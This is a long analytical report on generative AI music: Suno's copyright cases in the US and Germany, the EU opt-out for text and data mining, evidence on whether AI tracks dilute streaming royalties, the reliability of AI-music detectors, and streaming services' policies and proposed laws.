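Universal and Sony wanted to add tens of thousands of recordings to their original case against Suno. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV said these belonged in a parallel case, so the labels filed one on 18 September. On 30 October Suno asked the judge to pause the new case until he had ruled on fair use in the old one. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno argued that the first ruling may settle whether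 training was fair use, whether the dilution theory holds and whether section 1201 covers YouTube's cipher. Saylor had said in August that he could pause a parallel case.

The second suit greatly increases the possible damages. A copyright owner can ask for statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. The maximum is $84 million for 560 recordings and about $9 billion for 60,202, well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno. The minimum for 60,202 recordings is about $45 million. Courts seldom award the maximum for every work, and they may count all the songs on an album as one work. But damages on this scale give a company a strong reason to settle before a judge rules, in which case the court might never decide the fair use question.

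The labels' suits seek nothing for musicians who own their recordings. Justice, a country singer, filed his cases on behalf of independent artists. In a proposed class action, a judge must still decide whether the named musicians may represent everyone else. That decision matters to musicians with small catalogues, who could rarely afford to sue Suno alone.

Isbell, who signed the ARA letter, and several other musicians accuse Suno of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. The letter similarly complains of stolen voices and likenesses. A finding that Suno's training was fair use would not necessarily defeat their claim, because fair use limits copyright, not a person's control over her identity.

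The music-rights company Round Hill has sued over the use of 500 compositions, with more than $1 billion reportedly at stake. Statutory damages for 500 works are at most $75 million, so the larger figure must depend on other claims or another way of counting. The publishers' suits against Anthropic presumably concern lyrics, since its chatbot writes text, not music. In March 2025 a California judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on lyrics while the earlier suit by Universal and other publishers continued.

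### GEMA's win against Suno

GEMA, the German collecting society, sued Suno in January 2025 over the music of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA made no claim about the lyrics or the recordings. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on all six songs.

GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "Disco, late 70s". They specified no melody, chords or rhythm. Suno returned music that the judges considered recognisably the same. The ruling of 31 July 2026 covers three separate acts:

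- **Training.** Suno infringed American copyright by copying the songs in the United States to train its models, and fair use did not excuse it.
- **Storage.** The models contained the songs, so keeping those models on servers in Germany infringed German copyright.
- **Outputs.** Suno infringed German copyright again by making the resulting songs available, and it was responsible for them even though a user had typed the request.

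Suno argued that its models were far too small to hold their training data. The judges replied that they had to decide only whether the models held these six songs. They compared a model to an MP3 file, which discards much of the original sound but is still a copy. They also reasoned that many melodies could fit the same lyrics, such as those of "Forever Young", so if Suno repeatedly produces something close to the original melody, the model has probably retained it.

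That inference is convincing, but the evidence for "keeps finding" is weak. GEMA's side entered 338 requests for the six songs, from 4 for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos". For each song, it gave the court the one result that showed the infringement most clearly. GEMA said its other attempts had also produced infringing music. The judges held that repeating an identical request does not steer the model towards an answer, which seems right. One good match is enough to show that a model can reproduce a song, but not how often it will.

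The judges were less careful about this when they considered market harm. They noted that Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024 and thought that even one close copy in 176 requests would have a considerable effect. But that rate could apply only to people who paste in the full lyrics of a hit. GEMA did show that such people exist by pointing to YouTube tutorials on making covers with Suno.

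#### A German view of American fair use

The judges decided the training claim under American law because Suno had trained its models in the United States. They found that all four fair use factors counted against the company. Suno had copied creative works in full, its songs served the same purpose as the originals, and users could listen to them for free instead. The judges also held that the way Suno got round YouTube's cipher was a sign of bad faith.

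On the third factor, they accepted that Suno had explained why it needed complete songs, but objected that it had not said why it needed these six in particular. Any developer that trains on millions of songs would find this objection hard to answer, because it could always do without six of them.

The judges distinguished the American book cases from GEMA's mainly by their outputs. Neither group of authors had shown a chatbot reproducing a substantial part of a book, and Alsup had written that they "would have a different case" if the outputs were infringing. GEMA did show infringing outputs. It did not ask the judges to count lost fees for training licences, and its win did not depend on market dilution.

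This limits how much the ruling can help Universal and Sony. The judges accepted that training a music model can in general be transformative, and ruled against Suno because of what its model did with these songs. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* nevertheless presents the ruling as confirmation that AI firms need licences under American law. The labels in Massachusetts do not claim that Suno's songs infringe their recordings. An American judge could fully agree with the Munich court about "Daddy Cool" and still find the rest of Suno's training fair.

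#### What GEMA can enforce

Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the court's orders. It must also disclose its use of four of the songs and its income from them, and the court will decide the damages later. "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" are not among those four, probably because GEMA had agreements with only two of their three composers.

The judgment is not final, but GEMA can enforce the bans in the meantime if it provides security of €150,000 for each. The bans may not affect Suno much, since they concern six songs and the company has said it will retire the models GEMA tested. If a higher court endorsed the reasoning, the effect on Suno would be far greater, because GEMA represents over 100,000 members.

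According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, the Munich court could rule on copying in the United States in GEMA's case because of a German provision for collecting societies, and other copyright owners cannot use that provision. An American singer who signed the ARA letter would therefore have to bring her claim over Suno's training in an American court.

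#### The earlier case against OpenAI

GEMA had won a similar case against OpenAI in November 2025. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* explained that the case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had memorised and repeated. Very simple requests were enough to obtain the full lyrics of songs such as Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", according to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025). The judges held OpenAI liable both for the copies in its models and for the lyrics that users received.

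Memorisation is easier to infer from lyrics than from melodies, because a chatbot is very unlikely to produce several verses of someone else's song by chance, while two pop melodies can resemble each other by accident. The same chamber of the same court decided both of GEMA's wins, so they are not independent support for its position. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, whose view of memorisation will probably affect the Suno case too.

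A week before the OpenAI ruling, an English judge held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image-generating model that does not store its training pictures is not an infringing copy of them. The results differ, but the decisions may be compatible, since the Munich judges found that OpenAI's models contained particular songs.

### The European opt-out

European Union law has a specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, but no general fair use rule. Under Article 4 of a 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose, even commercially, unless the owner has reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable, so that the software collecting the data can detect it.

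The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held that the text and data mining exception applies to AI. A Hamburg appeal court had ruled the same way in December 2025, in a case about LAION, the non-profit that also published the largest list of songs in The Atlantic's search tool. A developer in Europe may therefore be able to assemble a training set of music without a licence, provided it has lawful access and the owners have not opted out. Headlines saying that unlicensed training is illegal in Germany are too broad.

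The Munich judges limited the exception to copies that a developer makes for analysis. If a song remains in the finished model, the developer has kept the work itself and not just information about it, so the exception does not cover that copy, whether or not the rightsholder opted out. The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works.

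That last remark could matter more than the result. Tests of music models have repeatedly found some memorised songs, and nobody has shown how to rule out memorisation completely. If higher courts adopt the Munich view, developers of music generators could seldom rely on the exception. If they reject it, whether unlicensed training is lawful will depend largely on whether rightsholders have opted out.

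GEMA had reserved its members' rights in the legal notice on its website. But Suno did not take the songs from that site, and software that downloads a video from YouTube would not normally check a collecting society's legal notice first. An opt-out that stays with each file would be more useful, but a musician would need everyone who posts her song to keep it attached.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose AI models to adopt a policy for respecting copyright and opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training data. Suno argued that these duties would make no sense if developers also needed licences. The judges replied that the summaries are meant to help copyright owners enforce their rights. An artist who learns from a summary that a developer used her songs still has to establish that the developer needed her permission.

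### What a final ruling would change for the artists

A final American ruling is probably years away. Saylor will receive the parties' motions in June 2027 and may decide that some issues need a trial. The losing side can then appeal.

If the labels win on training, AI companies will generally need licences for American recordings, and those that trained without them may owe damages. The ARA signatories would have been right about their first charge, that companies were using their work unlawfully as well as without permission. But the money would go to the copyright owners, so a signatory who sold her recordings would depend on her contract with her label for any share. Independent musicians might also get less than they expect for past copying, because American law generally allows statutory damages only for works registered before the infringement began.

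A ruling for the labels would not stop licensed companies from replacing musicians. Only a ruling based on market dilution would recognise competition from AI music as a legal harm, and even then copyright owners could still sell licences to train on their music.

If Suno wins on fair use, American developers could train on most released music without paying for a licence, and the labels would lose much of their bargaining power. Firms that already have licences might refuse to renew them on the same terms. Labels could still license uses that fair use may not cover, such as remixes of a particular hit. Artists could still sue over songs that copy their compositions or imitate their voices, and courts in Europe could require licences for models offered there.

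A court could also rule as in *Bartz*, that the training was fair use but the downloading was unlawful. Suno might then owe a large sum for the songs it downloaded from YouTube, but it could train its next model on copies it had bought. Ten million songs at about a dollar each would cost $10 million, less than a third of the $32 million that Suno once listed for computing, and artists would receive only their share of one sale for each song.

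## Whether AI music takes income from musicians

The signatories of the ARA letter predicted that AI output would "substantially dilute the royalty pools" that pay artists. Deezer and Apple Music have since published figures that allow a rough test. AI tracks make up between a third and a half of new uploads on these services, but at most 3% of streams and probably less than 1% of the streams that earn royalties. Most headlines cite the share of uploads, which doesn't measure dilution, because a track takes money from the pool only when a person or bot plays it.

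### Uploads

Deezer, a French streaming service with about 10 million subscribers, has run an AI detector on new music since January 2025. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), it was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by June 2026. The earlier figures in this table come from ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*, LexisNexis, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and *Deezer says 44% of songs uploaded to its platform daily are AI-generated*.

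| Month | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | About a third |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

Deezer's headline figure for June puts AI music above half of all uploads, but according to its notes this happened on peak days, so the month's average may have been a little lower. Wendel (2026) gave the same numbers for Deezer in October in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, so either the growth had paused or the company had not updated them.

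AI tracks have not crowded out human uploads. Ingham (2026) calculates in *The AI Music Streaming Flood* that if 75,000 AI tracks a day are 44% of the total, Deezer receives about 170,000 tracks a day, of which some 95,000 are human. In January 2025 the human figure was about 90,000. These figures don't show whether musicians earn as much from their music as they did then.

Deezer also says that it detected more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, but its other figures imply a total of about 35 million at most. It counted 13.4 million in 2025, and eight months at 60,000 to 90,000 a day would add 15 to 22 million. The difference may be older tracks that Deezer found when it scanned its back catalogue.

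Apple Music also receives many AI tracks. Oliver Schusser, who runs the service, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks it receives are "100% AI", according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*.

Most music on streaming services is hardly played, whether people or AI made it. Ingham calculated from industry data that the services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025. That year, 55.3 million of them had no plays, and 88% had fewer than 1,000. Storing an unplayed AI track costs money, but musicians do not pay for it directly. Services pass on an estimated 65–70% of their subscription revenue to rights holders, according to *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025), and can pay for their servers out of the rest.

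### How reliable the detectors are

All of these counts depend on software to identify AI-generated tracks. Deezer's detector looks for regular high-frequency peaks that music generators leave in their audio and that people usually cannot hear. Deezer says the tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones.

The detector did less well in *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, where its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on AI and human music) was 97.6%. If it mislabeled 2.4% of each kind, it would wrongly mark over 2,000 human tracks a day as AI on Deezer, whereas Deezer's own error rate implies fewer than ten. The total number of tracks marked as AI would hardly change, because the detector would miss a similar number of AI tracks. But the errors would matter a great deal to musicians whose albums were wrongly marked.

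People can also disguise AI music. *MUSEBENCH* showed that detectors can do substantially worse on music that a person and a model made together, and on tracks altered afterwards. Fraudsters have good reason to alter their tracks, so the services may be undercounting.

SubmitHub's July 2026 study classed 23.2% of releases as fully AI and 15.3% as partly AI. Its fully AI figure is lower than Deezer's, though one would expect the two to be closer because distributors usually send the same release to many services. SubmitHub's million tracks amount to perhaps a fifth of what Deezer receives in a month, and the two samples may differ. One detector may also be stricter than the other. For now, any single figure for the AI share of new music could be wrong by a factor of two.

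SubmitHub also asked artists about the tracks it had flagged this year, and 31% said they had used no AI. Simpson, in *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI*, suggested that the detector may be flagging some tracks wrongly, that some producers are ashamed to admit using AI, or both. Some may also be mistaken, since a producer can buy a sample without knowing that it was made with AI.

If all those artists were right, and the same error rate held across the whole study, the share of July releases containing AI would fall from 38.5% to about 27%, which is still a lot of music. But an error rate near 31% would make the detector a poor basis for decisions about individual artists. *AI detected in 40% of music released in July, study reveals* (Ross, 2026) reports that Bandcamp, Traxsource and GEMA already use the detector.

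The 15.3% is probably the less reliable part of the result. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that tracks made partly with AI are harder to detect (*Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) tried to identify AI vocals and AI accompaniment separately within one song. It got "a significant amount of false positives" and recommended that artists be able to appeal when such a tool could cost them money.

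### Streams, and the bots behind most of them

Fully AI-generated music accounts for 1–3% of streams on Deezer. The company gave that range in January 2026 and again in October, although AI uploads had grown by half in between. On Apple Music, the share was below 0.5% in April. In May, Apple told its partners that the share was "significantly less than 1%", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to 'keep music fair'*.

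Deezer says the share is low because it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. That must help, so Deezer's figure may not hold for services that recommend AI music freely. Spotify, which is far larger, has not published a comparable figure.

Deezer judged up to 85% of streams of AI-generated music on its platform fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. In a typical fraud, someone uploads tracks, has bots play them and collects the royalties. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, fraudsters now generate huge numbers of songs and play each one a few thousand times, because a few unknown songs with millions of plays would look suspicious. In 2026 a musician from North Carolina pleaded guilty to a scheme involving hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, according to the law firm Venable.

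The signatories of the ARA letter blamed large companies that wanted to replace artists. On Deezer, at least, those trying to take money from the royalty pool with AI music have mostly been fraudsters, who need no listeners. Streaming companies accept that this can hurt musicians. Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* concedes that such practices, if unchecked, "can dilute the royalty pool".

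However, AI music does not account for most streaming fraud. If AI tracks had 3% of Deezer's streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, they would make up about 2.6 percentage points of the 8% that Deezer judged fraudulent overall. So at least two-thirds of the fraudulent streams were of other music. Streaming fraud took money from musicians before Suno existed, and would continue if Suno closed.

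A fraudulent stream costs musicians money only if the service fails to catch it. Deezer does not pay royalties on those it detects. Apple excluded about 2 billion manipulated streams in 2025 and returned the royalties to the pool. But services cannot count the fraud they miss, so some of the remaining 15% of Deezer's AI streams may also come from bots. Apple puts manipulation at under 0.5% of its streams, a sixteenth of Deezer's figure. Apple Music has no free tier, which makes bot accounts more expensive to run, but a gap that large suggests the two companies also define or detect fraud differently.

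In *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV 2026*, Schomer (2026), an analyst at the data company Luminate, listed 14 AI acts that together had about 520 million American streams by late February 2026. Xania Monet alone had 117 million. Schomer compared the acts' streaming to that of typical emerging artists and noted that they had collected royalties. Several grew quickly around the time Suno released better models, though she thought playlists and recommendations might also explain the growth.

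Many people have AI music in their libraries without realising it. In a November 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. But *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, almost 57% brought at least one such track with them. The two figures come from different groups, and a library of thousands of tracks counts even if only one is AI-generated. The result still suggests that AI music reaches ordinary listeners on services that do not label it.

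### What dilution costs one musician

Suppose a streaming service divides a $1,000,000 royalty pool pro rata, by share of streams. Without AI music on the service, a musician with 0.1% of all streams of human-made music gets $1,000.

| AI share of all streams | Part of the AI streams the service excludes | Her payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1,000 |
| 3% | None | $970 |
| 3% | 85% | $995 |
| 20% | None | $800 |
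| 20% | 85% | $964 |

In this example, 300 of every 10,000 streams are of AI tracks and 9,700 are of human tracks, including 9.7 of hers. The service excludes 85% of the AI streams as fraud, which leaves 45. It then divides the pool among the remaining 9,745 streams, so she gets $995 for her 9.7. In general, if AI tracks have a share *a* of all streams and the service excludes a fraction *f* of the AI streams, she gets $1,000 × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *af*).

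The row with $995 is the closest to Deezer's situation, but it is only approximate because it uses the top of the company's range for streams and its highest figure for fraud. A loss of half a percent is small for one musician but substantial across a large service. Spotify paid out $11 billion in 2025, according to AI Musicpreneur, and half a percent of that is about $55 million. Whether Spotify's AI share resembles Deezer's is unknown.

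The example assumes a fixed pool and unchanged listening to human music, but in practice the pool is not fixed. Spotify's payments rose by 10% in 2025. If our musician's pool did the same, she would get $1,067 even with 3% of streams going to AI and no exclusions. That is more than she earned the year before, but $33 less than she would have earned without AI music. This makes dilution hard to see in a royalty statement. If AI music had 20% of streams, she would be no worse off only if it also caused the pool to grow by 25%.

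The other assumption matters more, because AI tracks are likely to replace some kinds of music and not others. Suppose mood music, such as piano pieces for studying, makes up 10% of listening, and AI takes 3% of all streams, entirely from that category. Total listening stays the same. A rock band whose fans play it as often as before still gets its full $1,000, while the average mood musician loses 30% of her streams and gets $700. An average loss of 3% could therefore mean severe losses for a small group of musicians.

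Losses to AI music also depend on how a service pays artists. Under user-centric payment, a service divides each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber played. The singer would then lose money to AI music only if her own fans played it. A bot account could redirect only its own subscription fee, which would make most streaming fraud unprofitable.

Dilution may soon come from licensed music as well. Spotify is building an AI remix tool with Universal, and its co-chief executive Alex Norström told investors that with the tool "one song becomes 10,000 songs, 100,000 songs". Ingham reported that all of Spotify's users will be able to play the remixes. The companies have not said whether royalties for the remixes will come from the ordinary royalty pool. If they do, artists who choose not to take part would still lose some royalties to the remixes.

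### What listeners say they want

If listeners dislike AI music, its share of streams may stay low. American surveys suggest that this dislike is growing. In May 2025, more people said they would be less interested in music if they knew it was AI-made than said they would be more interested, by 13 percentage points. Schomer found that by November the gap had grown to 20 points, and among the youngest listeners it had grown from 6 to 16. Respondents were least comfortable with new songs in the style of a human artist.

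The survey did not cover why people had changed their minds. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reports that Schomer told NPR musicians' campaigns may have had an effect, particularly on young fans. If she is right, open letters like ARA's could protect musicians' income a little even if no company signs the pledge.

The results of the Deezer survey, which Ipsos ran in eight countries, are more mixed. The share of streaming users who would try fully AI-generated music out of curiosity fell from 66% to 61% in a year, but the share who wanted to filter it out also fell, from 45% to 41%. Respondents distinguished between uses of AI. About 54% thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI in producing, mixing or mastering.

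These answers describe what people would do if they knew that a song was AI-made, and often they don't. In the 2025 edition of the same survey, 97% of respondents failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. The 3% who passed are fewer than chance would predict, since someone who guessed at random on each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Either those particular songs were misleading or respondents could answer that they didn't know. With just three songs, the test shows only that AI music can fool most people. That is enough to make their stated dislike an unreliable protection for musicians, because people who dislike AI music still dilute the royalty pool when they play it by accident.

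### The forecast that AI will take a quarter of creators' revenue

The most widely quoted figure on lost income is a forecast. In December 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, announced that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, or about €4 billion in that year and €10 billion over five years. Deezer's press releases and CISAC's collections report for 2025 repeat the figure, and all rely on the same study.

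CISAC's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) explains the method. In the second half of 2024, the consultancy PMP Strategy took the royalties that collecting societies gather for songwriters, composers and publishers, split them by source and projected each part to 2028 as if AI did not exist. It then estimated the share of each part that AI music would replace: 30% for digital uses and about 22% for television, radio and background music in public places. Multiplying the projected royalties by these shares and adding up the results gives the €4 billion.

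The estimate therefore depends on the replacement rates, which PMP did not observe. It set them in workshops with collecting societies, after about 50 interviews across music and film. The workshop participants knew the business well, but their organisations were lobbying for payment from AI firms. PMP declined to guarantee its conclusions.

The 24% also covers only money that passes through collecting societies, so it leaves out a singer's royalties from her record label, her concert fees and her teaching. And PMP compared the societies' future income with what they would collect without AI, rather than with what they collect now. If €4 billion is 24%, the societies would still collect about €12.5 billion in 2028, probably more than they did in 2023, before adjusting for inflation.

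PMP expected AI music to have about 5% of consumer streaming revenue in 2025 and about 20% of traditional streaming revenue by 2028. On Deezer, AI tracks get at most 3% of streams, and most of those streams earn nothing, so their share of revenue is probably under 0.5%. Apple's figures also suggest a small share. AI music's share of revenue on these two services is perhaps a tenth of what PMP predicted for 2025, though it could be quite different on Spotify or a service run by Suno. The 2028 forecast could still come true, but AI music would have to gain listeners much faster than it has so far.

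This does not refute the whole forecast, because PMP attributed only about €0.9 billion of the €4 billion to music streaming. PMP expected most of the rest to come from music in videos, television, games, shops and social media posts, for which there is far less data.

An earlier study reached a similar figure. *AI and Music*, which the German and French societies GEMA and SACEM commissioned from the consultancy Goldmedia, estimated that 27% of creators' revenue in the two countries would be at risk by 2028, or about €950 million in that year. Goldmedia finished the study in January 2024 and based its estimate on the societies' internal data and expert interviews. The two forecasts used similar methods and were made for similar clients, so their agreement is not strong evidence for either.

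### Work outside streaming

For many musicians, streaming was never the main source of income. De Rijk and Prey surveyed 1,198 musicians in Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea in March 2025 for the Oxford Internet Institute's *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era* (2026). They found that streaming helps musicians reach an audience but rarely pays enough to live on. Losing 3% of streaming income matters less to such a musician than losing a commission.

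Commissions and library music also work differently from a royalty pool. A music library sells ready-made tracks as background music for adverts and documentaries. If an advertiser uses an AI track instead, the composer loses her whole fee rather than half a percent of it. PMP expected this market to suffer most, with AI supplying 57% of the music that businesses use by 2028. The prediction is plausible, since a shop or a low-budget film-maker mainly wants something cheap that fits.

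There is surprisingly little evidence that AI music is taking income from musicians. PRS for Music, a British collecting society, surveyed more than 2,630 members and found that 79% worried about competition from AI music, according to Harteam Moore (2026), in *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music*. In another British study, by the musicians' body ISM, 73% of musicians said that unregulated AI threatened their living, as Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026) reported. These fears may well be justified, but the survey results do not show how much work musicians have lost.

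The ISM study *Brave New World?* gathered evidence from more than 10,000 creators in several fields, who described lost work and falling income, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Brave New World*. The clearest figures The Independent gave were for other professions. Nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or seen projects cancelled because of AI, and it had affected 58% of photographers. Image generators became good enough for commercial use before music generators did, so composers may be a year or two behind illustrators in losing work. Or clients may find music harder to replace.

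Even a clear fall in library income would not prove that AI had caused it. Berklee College of Music surveyed more than 1,000 video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors in 2026, and found that social platforms had overtaken music libraries as the main source of music for videos. A creator who picks a song from an app's menu no longer needs a library, whether or not the songs are AI-made. Composers are also using AI themselves. In Goldmedia's survey of late 2023, 52% of those who wrote for advertising and 47% of those who wrote library music had used it in their work. Some of them may be producing more tracks for the same clients, which would push down prices for the others.

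By contrast, a survey by Moises, an AI company whose app separates the instruments in a recording, found that more musicians had gained income from AI than lost it. Of the 983 people surveyed, all of whom earn money from music, about 26% said AI had increased their income, fewer than 4% said it had reduced it and 56% saw no change. The result is believable for the people who answered, because software that saves a working musician several hours can easily pay for itself. It is much weaker evidence about musicians in general, because a composer who lost her advertising work to an AI music generator and took another job is unlikely to fill in a survey from a music app.

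## Whether a voluntary pledge can protect musicians

No company appears to have made the pledge that the ARA signatories requested in April 2024. Axios mentioned no reply from an AI developer or streaming service in its report on the letter, and no later reply is publicly known. A company may have agreed privately, but musicians could hardly hold it to a promise they had never seen.

Streaming services have since made their own rules on AI music, and members of Congress have proposed several laws. The services' rules mostly cover where AI music may appear and how it is labeled, not how developers train their models.

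### Why a company might promise, or refuse

A company can change its rules much faster than a legislature can pass a law. Tidal, a streaming service owned by Jack Dorsey's company Block, started labelling fully AI-generated music in June 2026 and announced a ban on it that November. By contrast, the NO FAKES bill on AI copies of voices and faces has come before Congress four times in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

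A company can also apply one rule in every country where it operates, while national laws differ. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported in October that Australia was considering an opt-out plan for AI training, much like the one British musicians had fought.

Famous signatories can put pressure on companies, though probably more on some than on others. Spotify would struggle without Billie Eilish's music, but Suno's users can make songs whether or not she approves. McEvoy (2026) observed in *Guilt-free AI?* that AI music firms had begun to talk about ethics and transparency amid "a mounting backlash", and gave Suno as the main example. Suno was also facing lawsuits that could cost it billions of dollars, so it is hard to say how much public opinion contributed to its new tone.

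Competition gives AI firms a strong reason to refuse a voluntary pledge. Suppose two firms each sell a song generator for $10 a month, and licensing the training data would add $2 a month to the cost of serving each customer. If only one firm pays for licenses, it has to raise its price or accept less profit, and the other can undercut it. If both pay, both can charge $12 and keep most of their customers. Each firm might therefore promise to pay for licenses if the other did the same.

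The ARA pledge is harder to accept. Both firms sell a product that writes and performs songs, which is roughly what the signatories asked them not to sell, so they would lose much of their business even if every competitor kept the promise.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether a company kept a promise about training. Suno did not name YouTube as a source of its training recordings until September 2026. If it had promised in 2024 to use only licensed music, musicians would have had to trust the company.

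### What the streaming services have done

Streaming services can give up AI music more easily than Suno can. Tidal found that 96% of the tracks it had tagged as fully AI-generated had no plays in three months (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*). Boles argued that Tidal therefore gave up little by banning them, and that the decision would be much harder for a service whose AI tracks drew real listeners.

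Tidal will begin deleting AI-generated tracks on 9 December 2026. Robert Anderson, who leads Tidal at Block, expects to remove about 29 million and to turn away 80,000 to 85,000 more each day. Fully AI-generated music made up 43% of what Tidal received in the 90 days before the announcement, and Tidal attributed 94% of the tagged tracks to Suno. Tidal announced the deletions six weeks after the musicians' group UMAW demanded that streaming platforms refuse AI tracks, but it gave its own reasons and may not have been responding to UMAW.

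Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, called Tidal the first major streaming service to take this step. In January, Bandcamp, where musicians sell music directly to listeners, had already banned music made wholly or substantially by AI. Politis' *AI Used in Almost 40% of Songs Released in July* reported that Bandcamp also reserves the right to remove music it only suspects of being made by AI. The French service Qobuz has promised "zero-tolerance" for AI-generated content but still accepts music made with AI assistance, according to *French music streaming service Qobuz bans AI generated music*.

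Bandcamp's rule is broader than Tidal's because it covers music made "substantially" by AI. A version of Tidal's *AI Policy* from before the ban said the company acted only against wholly AI-generated recordings because detectors were not reliable enough for mixed ones. Tidal planned no action against AI-generated compositions. So a singer who records her own voice over a Suno backing track can probably stay on Tidal, as can a band that performs a song generated by Suno.

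The ban may not change musicians' pay much, because Tidal had already stopped paying royalties on fully AI-generated recordings on 29 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. Deleting the tracks mainly keeps listeners from choosing them over human music. Tidal has separately removed more than 65,000 tracks it suspected of copying real artists' names, which partly addresses the complaint about imitation.

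Tidal will probably reject some human recordings by mistake. It uses a detector from the French firm Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive says it wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of human tracks. Tidal's figures imply that it receives about 110,000 human tracks a day, so an error rate of 0.02% would mean about 20 wrongful rejections a day, or 8,000 a year. Artists could appeal against a wrong tag under the earlier policy, but Boles found no description of an appeals process for the ban.

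Deezer's rule is narrower. In July 2026 it said it would take down AI tracks that fraudsters had used to collect royalties and those that nobody had streamed for at least six months. Neither kind was costing musicians much, so removing them will add little to anyone's pay. Deezer leaves up the AI tracks that real people play, though it plans to let users hide them from search by the end of 2026.

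In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge, due in mid-September, for artist profiles whose name and pictures appear to present a realistic but AI-generated person. The company said the badge was "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". Someone who releases a Suno-generated album under her own name and photograph would therefore not get one, though a composer who uses an AI-generated face might, even if he writes every note himself.

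By default, Spotify will also not recommend music from profiles with the badge to listeners who do not follow them. But the music stays on the service, and the announcement does not mention withholding royalties. Spotify will first review profiles with larger audiences, and artists can appeal. Musicians can separately choose to disclose how they used AI on a particular song. Apple Music is introducing a label for music in which AI played a material role, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. This label gives listeners more information about the song than Spotify's badge does.

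None of these rules depends on whether a developer had permission to train its model. Tidal will delete a song made with Suno's partly licensed v6 just as it would one made with an earlier model. That suits musicians who fear being replaced, but it also means a developer can't get its model's songs onto Tidal by paying for training data.

### Certifying the training data

Certification, which Ed Newton-Rex's Fairly Trained offers, is the main voluntary measure that deals with training. A certifier can ask for licences that the public can't see, which helps when datasets are secret. But it still depends on the developer to produce complete records, and a firm that scraped its music from YouTube can choose not to apply.

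A certificate protects musicians only if customers care about it. An advertising agency worried about lawsuits might insist on a certified model, but someone making a birthday song probably won't. McEvoy asked how consumers could know whom to trust when so many AI music companies now advertise their ethics. The app company Moises, for instance, promotes a set of tools as trained on licensed data. The claim may well be true, but an advert is weaker evidence than an outside check.

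Suno's v6 would be hard to certify, because a certifier would have to decide whether the user data it was trained on had passed on anything from Suno's older, unlicensed models.

Licensed models can also bring musicians some money. Robert Kyncl told Warner's staff that its "artists and songwriters will share in revenue" from Suno's subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). The terms are secret, so Warner's songwriters cannot tell how much they will get. A certificate also would not stop the model from replacing them.

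### Laws on voices and likenesses

The law has gone furthest on imitation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act already protects voices, but it is only one state's law. The federal NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a right to control realistic AI copies of their voice or face. It would also require websites to have a process for removing them, but would protect some uses in news, parody and commentary, according to the campaign site Modern Action.

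The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained that the federal bill would override state laws on digital replicas except those that existed on 2 January 2025, so the ELVIS Act would survive. Singers in Tennessee could then rely on both laws. A state that had not acted by that date could not pass a stronger law later.

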